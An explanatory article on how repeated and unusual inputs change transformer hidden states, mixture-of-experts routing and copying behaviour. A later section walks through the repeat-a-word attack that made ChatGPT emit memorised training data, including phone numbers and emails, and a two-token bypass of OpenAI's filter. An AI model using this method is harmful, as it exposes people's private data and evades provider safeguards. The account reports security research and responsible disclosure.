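# How repetitive and unusual inputs change a language model's activations, expert routing and behaviour

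## How an input determines what a model computes

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses to transform its input, and these don't change in ordinary use. The activations, which are the intermediate results of the computation, differ with every prompt. Long repetition and unfamiliar text can push them into states that ordinary prose rarely produces. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which has many sub-networks but runs only a few for each piece of text, such inputs can also change which weights are used. Showing that either change affects what the model writes or does requires separate evidence.

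### Tokens, hidden states and attention

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and the vector then passes through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. The 2017 model had vectors of 512 numbers and stacks of six layers. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model used in much of the research on expert routing, has 48 layers, so a 1,000-token prompt produces 48,000 hidden states. An activation shift is a measured change in these vectors when the input changes but the weights stay the same.

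Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, carries information from one token to another. From every hidden state the model computes a query, a key and a value, three shorter vectors. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. A function named softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

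$$\text{softmax}(s)_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for the token is the average of all the values under those weights. For a whole prompt at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with $d_k$ the length of a key, Vaswani and colleagues write

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

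Several such operations, called heads, run in parallel (eight in the original transformer). In a model that generates text, a mask limits each token to information from itself and earlier tokens. The attention weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, and a large share often goes to an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives high weight regardless of its meaning.

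The second part of the layer, the feed-forward network, works on each token alone:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The feed-forward network expands the vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original transformer), sets the negative entries to zero, and shrinks the result back to its original size. The model adds the output of each part of a layer to that part's input, so a hidden state is a running sum of the earlier layers' contributions. After the last layer, a softmax converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

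A dense transformer uses every weight to process every token. An unusual prompt can produce unusual activations, but the same parts of the network run for every prompt.

### Experts and the router

An MoE model replaces the feed-forward network of a layer with $N$ of them in parallel, the experts, and adds a router that decides which ones a token will pass through. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, give the standard form. The router is a matrix $W_r$. Multiplied by the hidden state $x$ it yields one score per expert, $s = W_r x$, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$. The $k$ experts with the highest probabilities form the set $\mathcal{T}$, and the layer's output is their weighted sum:

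$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} p_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. The other experts do not run for this token.

Many models rescale the weights of the chosen experts so that they add up to 1. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a router that replaces softmax with a sigmoid, which maps each score to a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. The choice of experts still depends only on how their scores rank.

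Mixture-of-experts models can have many parameters while using little computation per token. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, has 384 experts per layer and activates eight for each token, using 32.6 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters, or about 3%. The older Mixtral picks two experts out of eight. In some schemes the experts pick the tokens, which guarantees an even load but requires seeing a whole batch of tokens at once. Li says top-$k$ routing has survived because batch-wide allocation poorly suits a model that writes one token at a time.

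### How a small change swaps an expert

Suppose a layer has four experts, $k = 2$, and the router gives a token the scores in the second column below, so experts 1 and 2 run. A slightly different prompt raises expert 3's score by 0.06 and leaves the others unchanged.

| Expert | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.335 (runs) | 2.00 | 0.329 (runs) |
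| 2 | 1.90 | 0.303 (runs) | 1.90 | 0.297 |
| 3 | 1.85 | 0.288 | 1.91 | 0.300 (runs) |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.50 | 0.073 |

No probability has moved by more than about 0.012, yet expert 3 has replaced expert 2. If the model rescales the chosen experts' weights, expert 2 had 47.5% of the mixture before and expert 3 has 47.8% after, so nearly half of the layer's output now comes from a different expert. This change in which experts run when the input changes is called a routing shift. Expert 4's router score would have to rise by more than 1.40 for it to be chosen.

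The set of chosen experts stays the same within a region of possible scores and changes abruptly at the region's border (*ProbMoE*, 2026). Gu (2026), in *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, measures how near a token is to such a border with the router margin, which is the weakest chosen score minus the strongest unchosen one. In the example, the margin is 0.05. If every score moves by less than half the margin, the chosen experts stay the same, because each chosen expert starts ahead of every unchosen one by at least the margin and stays ahead even if its own score falls while the other rises. *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) states this guarantee for scores, and *ReMoE* (2026) states it for probabilities. In the example, the selection cannot change if every score moves by less than 0.025. A larger move can change the selection, but does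 not always.

The size of an activation shift is a poor guide to whether a token's route will change. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) shows formally that the same error in the router's input can move a token near the border to new experts but leaves a token with a wide margin on its old ones. Direction also matters, because a shift that raises all scores equally leaves the ranking unchanged, however large it is. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that training pushes routers towards this kind of insensitivity. If all the hidden states in a batch share a common component, a router sensitive to it would send every token to the same experts. The pressure for an even load therefore trains the router to ignore that component and sort tokens by what remains. The proof covers a simplified router trained only for balance,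 so in a full model this effect is a tendency at most.

Swapping an expert in one layer also affects later layers. The new expert produces a different output, which changes the hidden state that the next router receives. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) therefore treats the route and the state as a feedback loop, in which a routing error can change later routing as well as add directly to the result.

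### Balance during training and its absence in use

Left to itself, a router tends to collapse. An expert that gets more tokens early on learns more, becomes the better choice, and so gets still more tokens, while the others, as *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes it, starve for data. Developers counter this with a load-balancing loss, an extra penalty in the training objective. In the version of Fedus and colleagues it is

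$$\text{loss} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the share of a batch's tokens that go to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives that expert over the batch. With four experts in equal use the sum multiplied by $N$ is exactly 1. If one expert takes 70% of the tokens and of the probability and the others 10% each, it is 2.08, and if one expert takes everything it is 4. The coefficient $\alpha$ was 0.01, large enough to spread the load and small enough not to drown the main objective of predicting text.

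Counts do not change smoothly, so training cannot adjust $f_i$ directly. *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (2026), which applies the same loss to attention heads, explains that training instead adjusts $P_i$, with a strength proportional to $f_i$, so the most used units lose the most probability. Fedus and colleagues also set a capacity, which is the maximum number of tokens per expert. Tokens above the limit skip the layer and keep their old hidden state. With the loss, this typically happened to fewer than 1% of tokens.

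A newer method, described by Teng, Li and Wen (2026) in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, replaces the penalty with a bias for each expert, which the router adds to the expert's score before selection. After every batch, training slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) compares the two approaches and measures how much the choice of expert reveals about the subject area of the text. A stronger penalty evened out the load but erased more of this information, while the bias methods balanced the load better and preserved more of the information. However, at the larger of the two model sizes that Teng and colleagues trained, the version with biases scored lower on average across seven tasks (0.643) than the version with the ordinary penalty (0.663).

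For unusual prompts, the set of tokens over which the load is balanced matters more. *Function Over Form* (2026) compares losses computed on each processor, over the whole batch, or within each sequence, and treats the last as an extreme case. A batch that mixes English prose, French, code and mathematics can use every expert equally even if each text uses only a quarter of them, so balance over the batch does not guarantee balance within any one prompt. Beam's developers evidently did not expect balance to carry over by itself to data unlike the pretraining text. To help it do so, they added a loss within each sequence, with a coefficient that the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes as relatively high.

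All of this applies only during training. When a trained model answers a prompt, there is no loss to minimise, and a bias keeps its final value from training. The standard router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the top $k$, and does not check how many other tokens those experts have received. *RepetitionCurse* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this lack of an explicit constraint during use as what allows prompts to overload a few experts. The most direct effect is delay, since operators often spread the experts over several processors (expert parallelism), which must wait for the busiest one. This delay can occur without any change in the words the model produces.

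### Concentration across tokens, confidence within one

Routing concentration is easy to confuse with router confidence. Routing concentration is the degree to which a prompt's tokens all go to the same few experts, so measuring it requires counting over many tokens. Router confidence is how strongly the router favours the chosen experts over the others for a single token.

For concentration, *MoRE* (2026) and Huang and colleagues both use normalised entropy. With $q_i$ as expert $i$'s share of all the assignments in a layer, it is

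$$H = \frac{-\sum_i q_i \log q_i}{\log N}$$

It equals 1 when the load is even and falls as the load concentrates. When each token goes to $k$ different experts out of $N$, it cannot fall below $\log k / \log N$, which is 0.5 for two experts out of four and about 0.43 for eight out of 128. A value near 0.43 in a model that uses eight of 128 experts therefore means that almost all of the load falls on the same eight experts. Someone who expects a minimum of 0 could easily miss this.

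Now take two prompts of 100 tokens each, in a layer with four experts and $k = 2$:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, tokens 1–50 | 0.26, 0.26, 0.24, 0.24 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Probabilities, tokens 51–100 | 0.26, 0.26, 0.24, 0.24 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.49, 0.49 |
| Tokens per expert | 100, 100, 0, 0 | 50, 50, 50, 50 |
| Normalised entropy of the load | 0.5 (the minimum) | 1 |
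| Gap between chosen and unchosen | 0.02 | 0.48 |

In prompt A, every token takes the same route, though the router scores that route only slightly above the alternatives. In prompt B, the load is perfectly even across experts, and the experts chosen for each token score far above the rest. An experimenter who measured only the load would report extreme routing for A and nothing unusual for B.

In real models too, a router can grow more confident while the load across experts becomes less even. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How to Loop MoE*, found this in small models that send each token through the same layers several times. In one series, they increased the experts per layer from eight to 64 while keeping the total number of experts fixed. The load became less even, confidence rose, and after long training the 64-expert design predicted text best. Both measures depend on the number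 of experts, so the researchers treat these changes only as trends. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, ran the same passages in English and twelve other languages through four open models. They measured confidence by the entropy of each token's routing probabilities. To measure concentration, they drew 500 random pairs of tokens from each text and divided the number of experts each pair shared by the number of distinct experts it used. In the last layers, tokens of non-English text shared far more experts than tokens of English text, and confidence also rose more steeply with depth. The researchers suspect that only a few late experts specialise in other languages, which would explain both findings.

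### Kinds of repetition and kinds of unfamiliarity

Repetitive input here means a prompt in which a single token, a phrase or a user's whole request recurs many times in one conversation. The amount of variety depends on what is repeated. When a prompt repeats one token a thousand times, only the position changes, but a hundred requests to summarise a hundred articles contain a lot of new text.

Two other phenomena are also called repetition. One is repetition in the training data, which changes the model's weights. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models repeatedly on the same data. MoE models began to perform worse at four passes, while dense models with the same number of active parameters handled eight. After 32 passes, the MoE models performed worse than the dense ones. This result concerns what a model memorises, not how a trained model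 handles a repetitive prompt. The other phenomenon is repetition in the output, when a model gets stuck writing the same sentence endlessly. Because the model reads its own earlier words as input, the loop soon gives it a repetitive context. An experiment with a repetitive prompt can show what such a context does, but not why the loop began.

"Out-of-distribution", the usual term for text unlike what a model trained on, is even looser. A text can contain rare tokens, or common tokens in an order that nobody would write. It can be longer than anything in the training data; Vaswani and colleagues chose their method of marking positions partly because they hoped it would extend to greater lengths. Its topic can be unfamiliar, or the task can be harder than usual, as with an olympiad problem in everyday words. Any of these can occur without the others. Huang and colleagues apply the term to prompts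 that repeat one token, which may be a common word; only the arrangement, and sometimes the length, is unusual. Bandarkar and colleagues used passages in Bambara, a West African language in which the models scored close to chance on reading comprehension. The wording was unfamiliar, but the content was the same as in English. There is no reason to expect repeated tokens and Bambara passages to move hidden states in the same direction, so a finding about one has to be tested on the other before it can be assumed to hold there.

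### Three links to test

The claim that strange inputs make a model behave strangely by changing its internals has three steps, and any one of them can be false even if the other two are true.

Any change of wording changes some of a model's hidden states. A type of input has a characteristic effect only if it changes them more than an ordinary change of text does, and in the same way from prompt to prompt. One possible measure is the spread of the hidden states in a layer, which Huang and colleagues define as the average squared distance of the tokens' hidden states from their common centre. Very low spread would mean that the rest of the model receives nearly the same hidden state for every token.

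Only in mixture-of-experts (MoE) models do activations also determine routing, because the router computes its scores from the hidden state. Whether a given shift in the hidden state changes the selected experts depends on the shift's direction and the margin between the experts' scores, so researchers have to count actual changes of expert.

Behaviour is harder to change than activations or routing. A behaviour shift is a measured change in what the model outputs or does. It can come directly from altered activations, with no change of expert, or from a changed route. The effect of a changed route depends on which expert replaces the original. Two experts may compute nearly the same thing, but Teng and colleagues argue that lower-ranked experts receive weaker training and that a shift in the type of input can send tokens to them. A different prompt also gives the model different information,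 which may change the answer without any unusual internal state, so this explanation has to be ruled out.

Correlations cannot separate these possibilities, so the better experiments change part of the model's computation directly. Gu added numerical noise to a model's stored attention data and compared four runs: the clean model, the noisy model, the noisy model forced to use the clean run's experts, and the clean model forced to use the noisy run's experts. The difference between the second and third runs measures how much of the damage passes through routing when the noise is present. The method works because every run uses the same text, so each token has a clean route to copy. When the prompt changes, as it must in any test of repetition or unfamiliar wording, there is often no matching token to copy a route from.

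## Why repetition makes hidden states alike and copying more likely

Repetition in a prompt has two effects that are easily confused. A very long run of one token pushes the hidden states of the later repeats towards a single vector, which makes it hard for the model to recover the run's length or the text before it. This convergence follows from how attention is computed. The other effect is copying, in which a few repeats of a phrase make the model more likely to write it again. Copying depends on attention heads that develop during training, and about ten repeats are enough to produce it.

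### How a long run dilutes the rest of the prompt

In a prompt with a prefix of $k$ tokens followed by $n$ copies of one token, the last copy can attend to the whole prefix and to all $n$ copies, including itself. If all its attention scores are equal, softmax gives every token the same weight, so the prefix's share of the attention is $k/(k+n)$. The second column below gives this share for $k = 10$.

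| Repeats | Prefix share, equal scores | Prefix share, prefix tokens score 5 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 99% |
| 100 | 9% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 13% |

Trained models give tokens unequal scores, and the first token often scores far above the rest. In the third column, each prefix token scores 5 points higher than a repeat, so its weight is $e^5$, or about 148, times a repeat's. Adding repeats still dilutes the prefix, but its share falls to 1% only after about 147,000 of them.

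### The convergence theorem

In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) state dilution as a theorem and prove it. As $n$ grows with the prefix fixed, the final hidden state of the last copy approaches the one that token would have if it were the entire prompt. For example, the hidden state of the thousandth "poem" comes to resemble that of a "poem" with nothing before it.

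1. The vocabulary is finite and the weights are fixed, so attention scores stay within some range. No single token can then hold more than $e^{\delta}/n$ of the attention, where $\delta$ depends on the width of that range. The whole prefix holds at most $ke^{\delta}/n$.
2. In the first layer all copies of the token have the same value vector $v$. However they share the remaining attention, together they contribute a multiple of $v$.
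3. The attention output for the last copy is therefore $v$ plus an error due to the prefix. If $r$ is the length of the longest value vector, the error is at most

$$\frac{2rke^{\delta}}{n}$$

4. A token alone in a prompt can attend only to itself. Its weight is 1 and its attention output is exactly $v$.
5. The feed-forward network can stretch a small difference by at most a fixed factor, so after the whole first layer the gap between the two states still shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.
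6. The same reasoning carries the result through each later layer.

The published version of the last step treats the second layer as if it received only the last copy's state, but attention in that layer also uses the states of the early copies, which have not converged. The conclusion still holds. If the $i$-th copy's state is off by about $C/i$ for some constant $C$, the average error over $n$ copies is about $C\ln(n)/n$, which also goes to zero, but more slowly than the $1/n$ rate that holds only for the first layer.

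Causal masking hides later tokens, so the prefix's states stay the same however many repeats follow, and the first token in a prompt attends only to itself. The mask also provides information about token order. Without the mask or any marking of positions, a 1 would have the same state in "10" and "1100", because the attention average would depend only on the ratio of ones to zeros.

Step 2 depends on how the model encodes positions. Most current models use rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so the attention scores stay bounded, and RoPE doesn't change the values. The original transformer instead added a position vector to each token's embedding, which gives identical tokens at different positions different values, so the proof doesn't apply as written.

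Yona and colleagues also measured the convergence in LLaMa-2, an open model from 2023. They gave it a short prefix followed by up to 500 copies of "cat", "dog", "the" or "bla", and compared the first attention layer's output with its output for the same token alone. The distance between the two shrank clearly within 500 repeats. This is good evidence for the first layer, where the theory is simplest. The resemblance matters because models treat a first token specially. The same researchers link this special treatment to attention sinks and to models' failure to keep repeating a word.

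The proof also assumes that layers are continuous, but a mixture-of-experts layer's output jumps where the choice of experts changes. Unless the lone token's state lies exactly on such a boundary, states close enough to it get the same experts and the argument still works.

### Representational collapse and rounding

A year earlier, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) had proved a related result about pairs of prompts in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*. One prompt is any sequence of tokens, and the other is the same sequence with its last token repeated once more. As the sequence grows, the final hidden states of the two prompts become arbitrarily close, which the researchers named representational collapse. The earlier tokens can vary freely because only the last one has to repeat.

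*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers through the Lens of Graph Neural Networks* (Lee, 2025) leaves out that last condition when it describes collapse as affecting two sequences that are identical except for their last token. The theorem is narrower and doesn't cover such sequences. Each layer adds a token's existing state back to its new one, so the states of a final 0 and a final 1 can remain different however long the sequences are.

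The theorem also assumes that the influence of position fades to zero with distance. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that later work casts doubt on this assumption for RoPE, and they rely on experiments for that case. The assumption matters because, as they show, the two sets of attention weights never converge if the attention scores alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 in one sequence and 0, 1, 0, 1 in the other.

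With unlimited precision, a later layer could amplify the difference between two states that are close but not identical. Computers round numbers, though, so a small enough difference can disappear. With equal attention scores and a ten-token prefix, 100 repeated tokens receive 0.9091 of the attention, and 101 receive 0.9099. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, both round to 0.910. A real model spreads information over thousands of numbers, so this toy case doesn't predict the length at which a given model will fail, but it shows why states become identical after fewer repeats at lower precision. Barbero and colleagues warn that quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save computation, should have the same effect.

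Rounding can even make the states exactly equal. If a computer adds 1 repeatedly in bfloat16, the total sticks at 256, because 257 rounds back down. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) bases a proof on this effect. When softmax adds up its terms one at a time with rounding, a long enough run of one token makes the sums stop changing, and further repeats leave the next-token scores identical. The model then can't copy a long run and stop in the right place, because the same scores that made it write the last token will make it write another. The proof covers only models that don't mark position, or that mark it by adding a term to the attention scores that depends on distance and becomes constant at long range. It does not cover RoPE, and it depends on the order and precision of the additions.

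### Over-squashing

Over-squashing is the loss of a token's influence within a single prompt, whereas collapse involves a comparison between two prompts. The final hidden state has a fixed size but has to summarise everything before it, and some tokens have almost no effect on it. The term comes from graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a network. A transformer can be seen as a graph neural network with attention as the links.

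Barbero and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much the final state can change when one input token changes. Information from that token can reach the final state by many paths, moving forward or staying in place at each layer. To calculate the limit, they multiply the attention weights along each path, add up the products and scale the total by a constant. Early tokens have more paths. In a five-token prompt with three layers, 15 paths lead from the first token to the final state and only one leads from the last token. This suggests that early tokens have more influence, but their actual influence may be well below the limit. The calculation also assumes that attention weights don't depend on the text, whereas a trained model can give a late token a very large weight.

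Over-smoothing is a third kind of loss, in which repeated mixing over many layers makes the hidden states of tokens in one prompt more alike. Lee attributes over-smoothing to depth and over-squashing to the pattern of connections. A long run of one token can make hidden states alike both within a prompt and between prompts. The states of the late repeats all approach the same vector, so the states in that layer vary less, and runs of different lengths end in nearly the same state.

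### Tests on counting and copying

The 2024 experiments by Barbero and colleagues used Gemini 1.5, then a leading Google model, and the open model Gemma 7B. When asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, Gemini began to answer "one" instead of "zero" at about 300 digits. Asking for the first digit of a zero followed by ones was easier, as expected from the path counts. Mixing zeros among the ones helped, and so did a hint that the answer was not necessarily a 1. In tasks that involved counting or adding up ones, errors grew quickly with length, and the most common answer was 100, which looks more like a guess at a round number than a count.

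The researchers asked Gemma to count a string of ones, then added another one and compared the model's final hidden states for the two strings. At around 50 digits, the difference between the states approached the limit of numerical precision. With random digits the difference also fell, but much more slowly. In a copying task, a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart. Tokenisers complicate tests like these because they may merge several digits into one token.

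Newer models still sometimes fail to copy long runs of the same letter. In October 2026 Guo and colleagues reported copying tests on Qwen3.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The test strings were 30 to 3,000 letters long and consisted of random letters, blocks of the same letter averaging about 100 letters each, or one letter throughout. The models copied random strings almost perfectly but sometimes failed badly on the repetitive ones, writing far too many letters or stopping early. Qwen3.5 returned nothing 112 times, always on repetitive strings. The repetition remains after letters are merged into tokens. For example, one common tokeniser turns 300 b's into 75 copies of the token "bbbb".

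These tests measured only outputs, so they can't show that the hidden states had collapsed. The same researchers got better evidence about the cause by training small models from scratch to copy strings of up to 2,000 letters. Near that length, six-layer models with RoPE copied 97% of random strings exactly but only 26% of single-letter strings, with large differences between training runs. A two-layer model that marked position only by rotating the values copied every string in all three conditions.

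The value rotations had periods of 5, 7, 11 and 13 positions, which together give every offset up to 5,005 a distinct code. Accuracy stayed near perfect up to a length of 5,000, two and a half times the longest training string. Just past 5,005, where the codes start to repeat, accuracy on random strings dropped below 1%, so the models were evidently using the codes. When identical tokens have different values, the assumption in step 2 of the convergence proof no longer holds, and the failure also disappeared in these small models.

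Models can also miscount when their hidden states haven't collapsed and still encode the count. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how often "apple" appeared in a list of ten apples, and three answered wrongly. In one of them, Llama-3.2-1B, a linear probe (a simple regression from hidden state to count) recovered the number of repeats almost perfectly at every layer after the embedding, for lists of 3 to 15 words. The model still answered 8 for the ten apples. Venkatesh compared the leading answer before and after each part of each layer and traced the 8 to the feed-forward network in layer 14, about seven-eighths of the way through the model. Switching that network off changed some wrong answers but never produced the right one.

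The probe had only 13 prompts of this kind to learn from, and longer lists also made longer prompts, so it may have recovered prompt length instead of the number of apples. Either way, the states for different lengths were distinguishable. In the larger Llama-3.2-3B, putting commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the words restored the correct answer, although the count had been readable from the states without them. If adding commas helps a model count, that is therefore only weak evidence that the states had collapsed.

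### What the theorem predicts at ordinary lengths

Under the convergence theorem, the difference falls below any chosen size if the run is long enough, but the theorem gives no usable run length for a particular model. The constant $e^{\delta}$ may be huge, and each layer may amplify the remaining difference. If each of 32 layers could double it, the worst-case bound would grow by a factor of more than four billion. Measurements in LLaMa-2's first layer suggest that actual states may converge much sooner, but confirming this requires measurement.

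A ten-token prefix is also not typical, because commercial assistants usually place instructions before the user's first message. With 2,000 tokens of instructions and equal attention scores, the prefix would still receive two-thirds of the attention after 1,000 repeats. Reducing its share to 1% would take 198,000 repeats.

The theorem also covers only the repetition of a single token. When a phrase recurs, the prefix still loses weight, but the words of the phrase have different values, so the result is not the state of any one token alone. The proof also gives no reason to expect that a hundred requests, each about a different article, will end in a collapsed state.

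Some models also limit attention to a window of recent tokens in some layers. Barbero and colleagues recommend this as a remedy because it stops the number of competing tokens from growing. This is reasonable for varied text, but when a single token repeats for longer than the window, the limit makes the problem worse, because attention in the first layer then reaches only identical values and outputs exactly $v$. A layer without the limit can still carry information from further back.

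### Heads that continue a pattern

A model can copy earlier text without its hidden states becoming alike. In the sequence A B C A B, a natural continuation is C, and transformers learn a two-part mechanism for finding it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal mechanisms, describes how this works in a small model. An attention head in an early layer adds information about the previous token to each token's state, so the state of C contains information about B. At the second B, a head in a later layer, called an induction head, matches B against this information, attends to C, and raises the probability that C comes next.

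Elhage and colleagues introduced the idea of induction heads in 2021, according to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025). Olsson and colleagues then found that these heads form suddenly early in training and that removing them eliminates most in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. The causal evidence is clearest in small attention-only models, and the mechanism is more complicated in larger ones, according to the review.

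In a run of one repeated token, every copy after the first follows the same token, so an induction head finds many matches that all point to the same continuation. The model can easily write another copy, but stopping at the right number is hard because the matches don't show how many copies it has already written. Guo and colleagues give this ambiguity as a reason why long runs are hard to copy, and it applies whether or not the hidden states have converged.

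### How repetition strengthens a continuation

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, measured how quickly repetition raises the probability of copying. When they repeated the sentence "Answer is A" to LLaMA-7B, the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They then tested 1,000 sentences from each of three sources, one of which was random words, on models with 125 million to 65 billion parameters. Repeating a sentence ten times greatly raised its probability in every model. The probability of the random-word sentences started near zero and could approach 1.

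The researchers looked for the smallest unit that produces the effect by keeping a few tokens of a random sentence fixed and replacing the others each time. With ordinary words, this would turn "Apple there is red" into "Apple logo is red" and then "Apple juice is red". A single recurring token became more probable. When two recurring tokens were side by side, the average probability rose from near 0 to about 0.4 within several repeats. When other tokens separated them, it rose to about 0.2, and the distance between them made little difference. Reinforcement was stronger in larger models, especially between separated tokens.

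The researchers attribute this to the training objective. In ordinary text, words that have already appeared together are more likely to appear together again, and a model has to reflect this to predict text well.

Reinforcement is often useful, but it can also mislead the model. LLaMA-65B learned from a few multiple-choice examples to answer with one of the letters A to D. It still did so after the researchers replaced the questions and answer texts in those examples with random tokens, so the recurring labels were enough to produce this behaviour. In one illustration of the misleading effect, the model had to judge whether sentences were positive. Its examples repeated "Circulation revenue has increased by 5% in Finland" with the answer "True". It then also answered "True" when "decreased" replaced "increased", because the repeated pattern outweighed the changed word.

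This result holds for repeated formats as well as repeated tokens, so it is relevant to a user who makes the same kind of request many times. The effect appears after only a handful of repeats, when dilution may have barely begun. But the result is about the probability of particular words, and a habit of answering in the same format is a smaller change than a shift in an assistant's character or goals.

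### Different mechanisms behind the same loop

A model can also start repeating itself after ordinary text. To test whether copying heads explain this too, Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, cut 16,000 human-written sentences to their first 50 characters. They had Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, continue each one by always choosing the most probable token, and 82% of the continuations ended in a loop. For each loop, they made a second prompt that contained the looping passage twice. This gave them two loops with the same repeated words, one that arose from natural text and one that arose from copying.

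After natural text, the model assigned high probability to the looping words from the first cycle onward. With the copying prompts, the probability was low after a single copy and rose sharply once the context held two. Selection may explain part of the early difference, because the natural prompts were chosen for leading to loops and the copying prompts were not.

Randomness also affected the two kinds of loop differently. The researchers let the model sample from a wider range of probable tokens, a standard way to prevent repetition. After several cycles, the model still produced almost the same passage when given copying prompts. It often repeated itself after natural text too, but the repeated text was different. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to make models waste computation, also distinguishes two mechanisms. It describes natural loops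 as a fallback that appears early in training, in which attention falls on uninformative tokens such as line breaks.

Mahaut and Franzon also estimated how strongly each attention head favoured the loop's next word over the strongest alternative. In natural loops, many heads contributed a little. In copying, most heads contributed almost nothing, a few strongly favoured the loop's next word, and some favoured the alternative. The difference was weaker in the smallest model they tested, which has 70 million parameters. They had to run the largest, which has 6.9 billion, at reduced precision. Two heads in Pythia-1.4B were active in both conditions, but in natural loops they peaked about two cycles later, after the model had produced two copies of the passage itself. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that one mechanism starts a natural loop and that the repeated text then activates the copying mechanism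 as well.

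## How repeated tokens trigger the attention-sink circuit

In most models, a few neurons greatly enlarge the hidden state of the first token, which becomes an attention sink. A long enough run of one repeated token can activate the same neurons, because the late copies come to resemble a first token. Researchers discovered this while trying to explain a strange failure of ChatGPT.

### The failure in ChatGPT

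In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model then used in ChatGPT, to repeat a single word. It did so several hundred times, then switched to unrelated text. Much of this was nonsense, but a small part copied the model's training data word for word.

The researchers counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched a nine-terabyte collection of web text. For about $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. The model produced memorised text about 150 times as often as it did under earlier methods. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers or email addresses. The automatic matching probably missed many copied passages. In a sample of 494 outputs,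 it found only 70, while a manual web search found 150.

Only words that form a single token caused the failure, and the most effective of these produced over 100 times as much memorised text as the least effective. In the related model GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, for which token probabilities are available, the probability of another repeat fell abruptly from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repeats of a single-token word. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand repeats.

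Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI of their findings on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024), an account by two Dropbox security engineers, reports that by then OpenAI had begun to block prompts containing long runs of one token. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reported that ChatGPT had also begun to flag requests to repeat a word forever as a violation of its terms. The Dropbox team then found that repeated two-token phrases still made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produce memorised text, and told OpenAI on 24 January 2024. Within five days, OpenAI had extended the filter to those phrases and added a time limit for long requests.

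The Dropbox result and the finding that only one-token words work come from different tests, so they may not contradict each other. Nasr and colleagues asked the model to write the repeats, while Breitenbach and Wood put thousands of them in the prompt. The convergence theorem alone can't explain the two-token case.

### What attention sinks do

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) shows how one head of Gemma 7B uses an attention sink when it has no relevant token to attend to. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply. Otherwise, it attends to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a marker that software usually places before the text. The BOS token has the shortest value vector in the prompt, and the apostrophe has the longest.

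Suppose the BOS value vector has length 0.1, the other value vectors have length 1, and the head gives BOS 95% of its attention. The head's output then has length at most 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145. This adds little to the hidden state, so the sink almost switches the head off.

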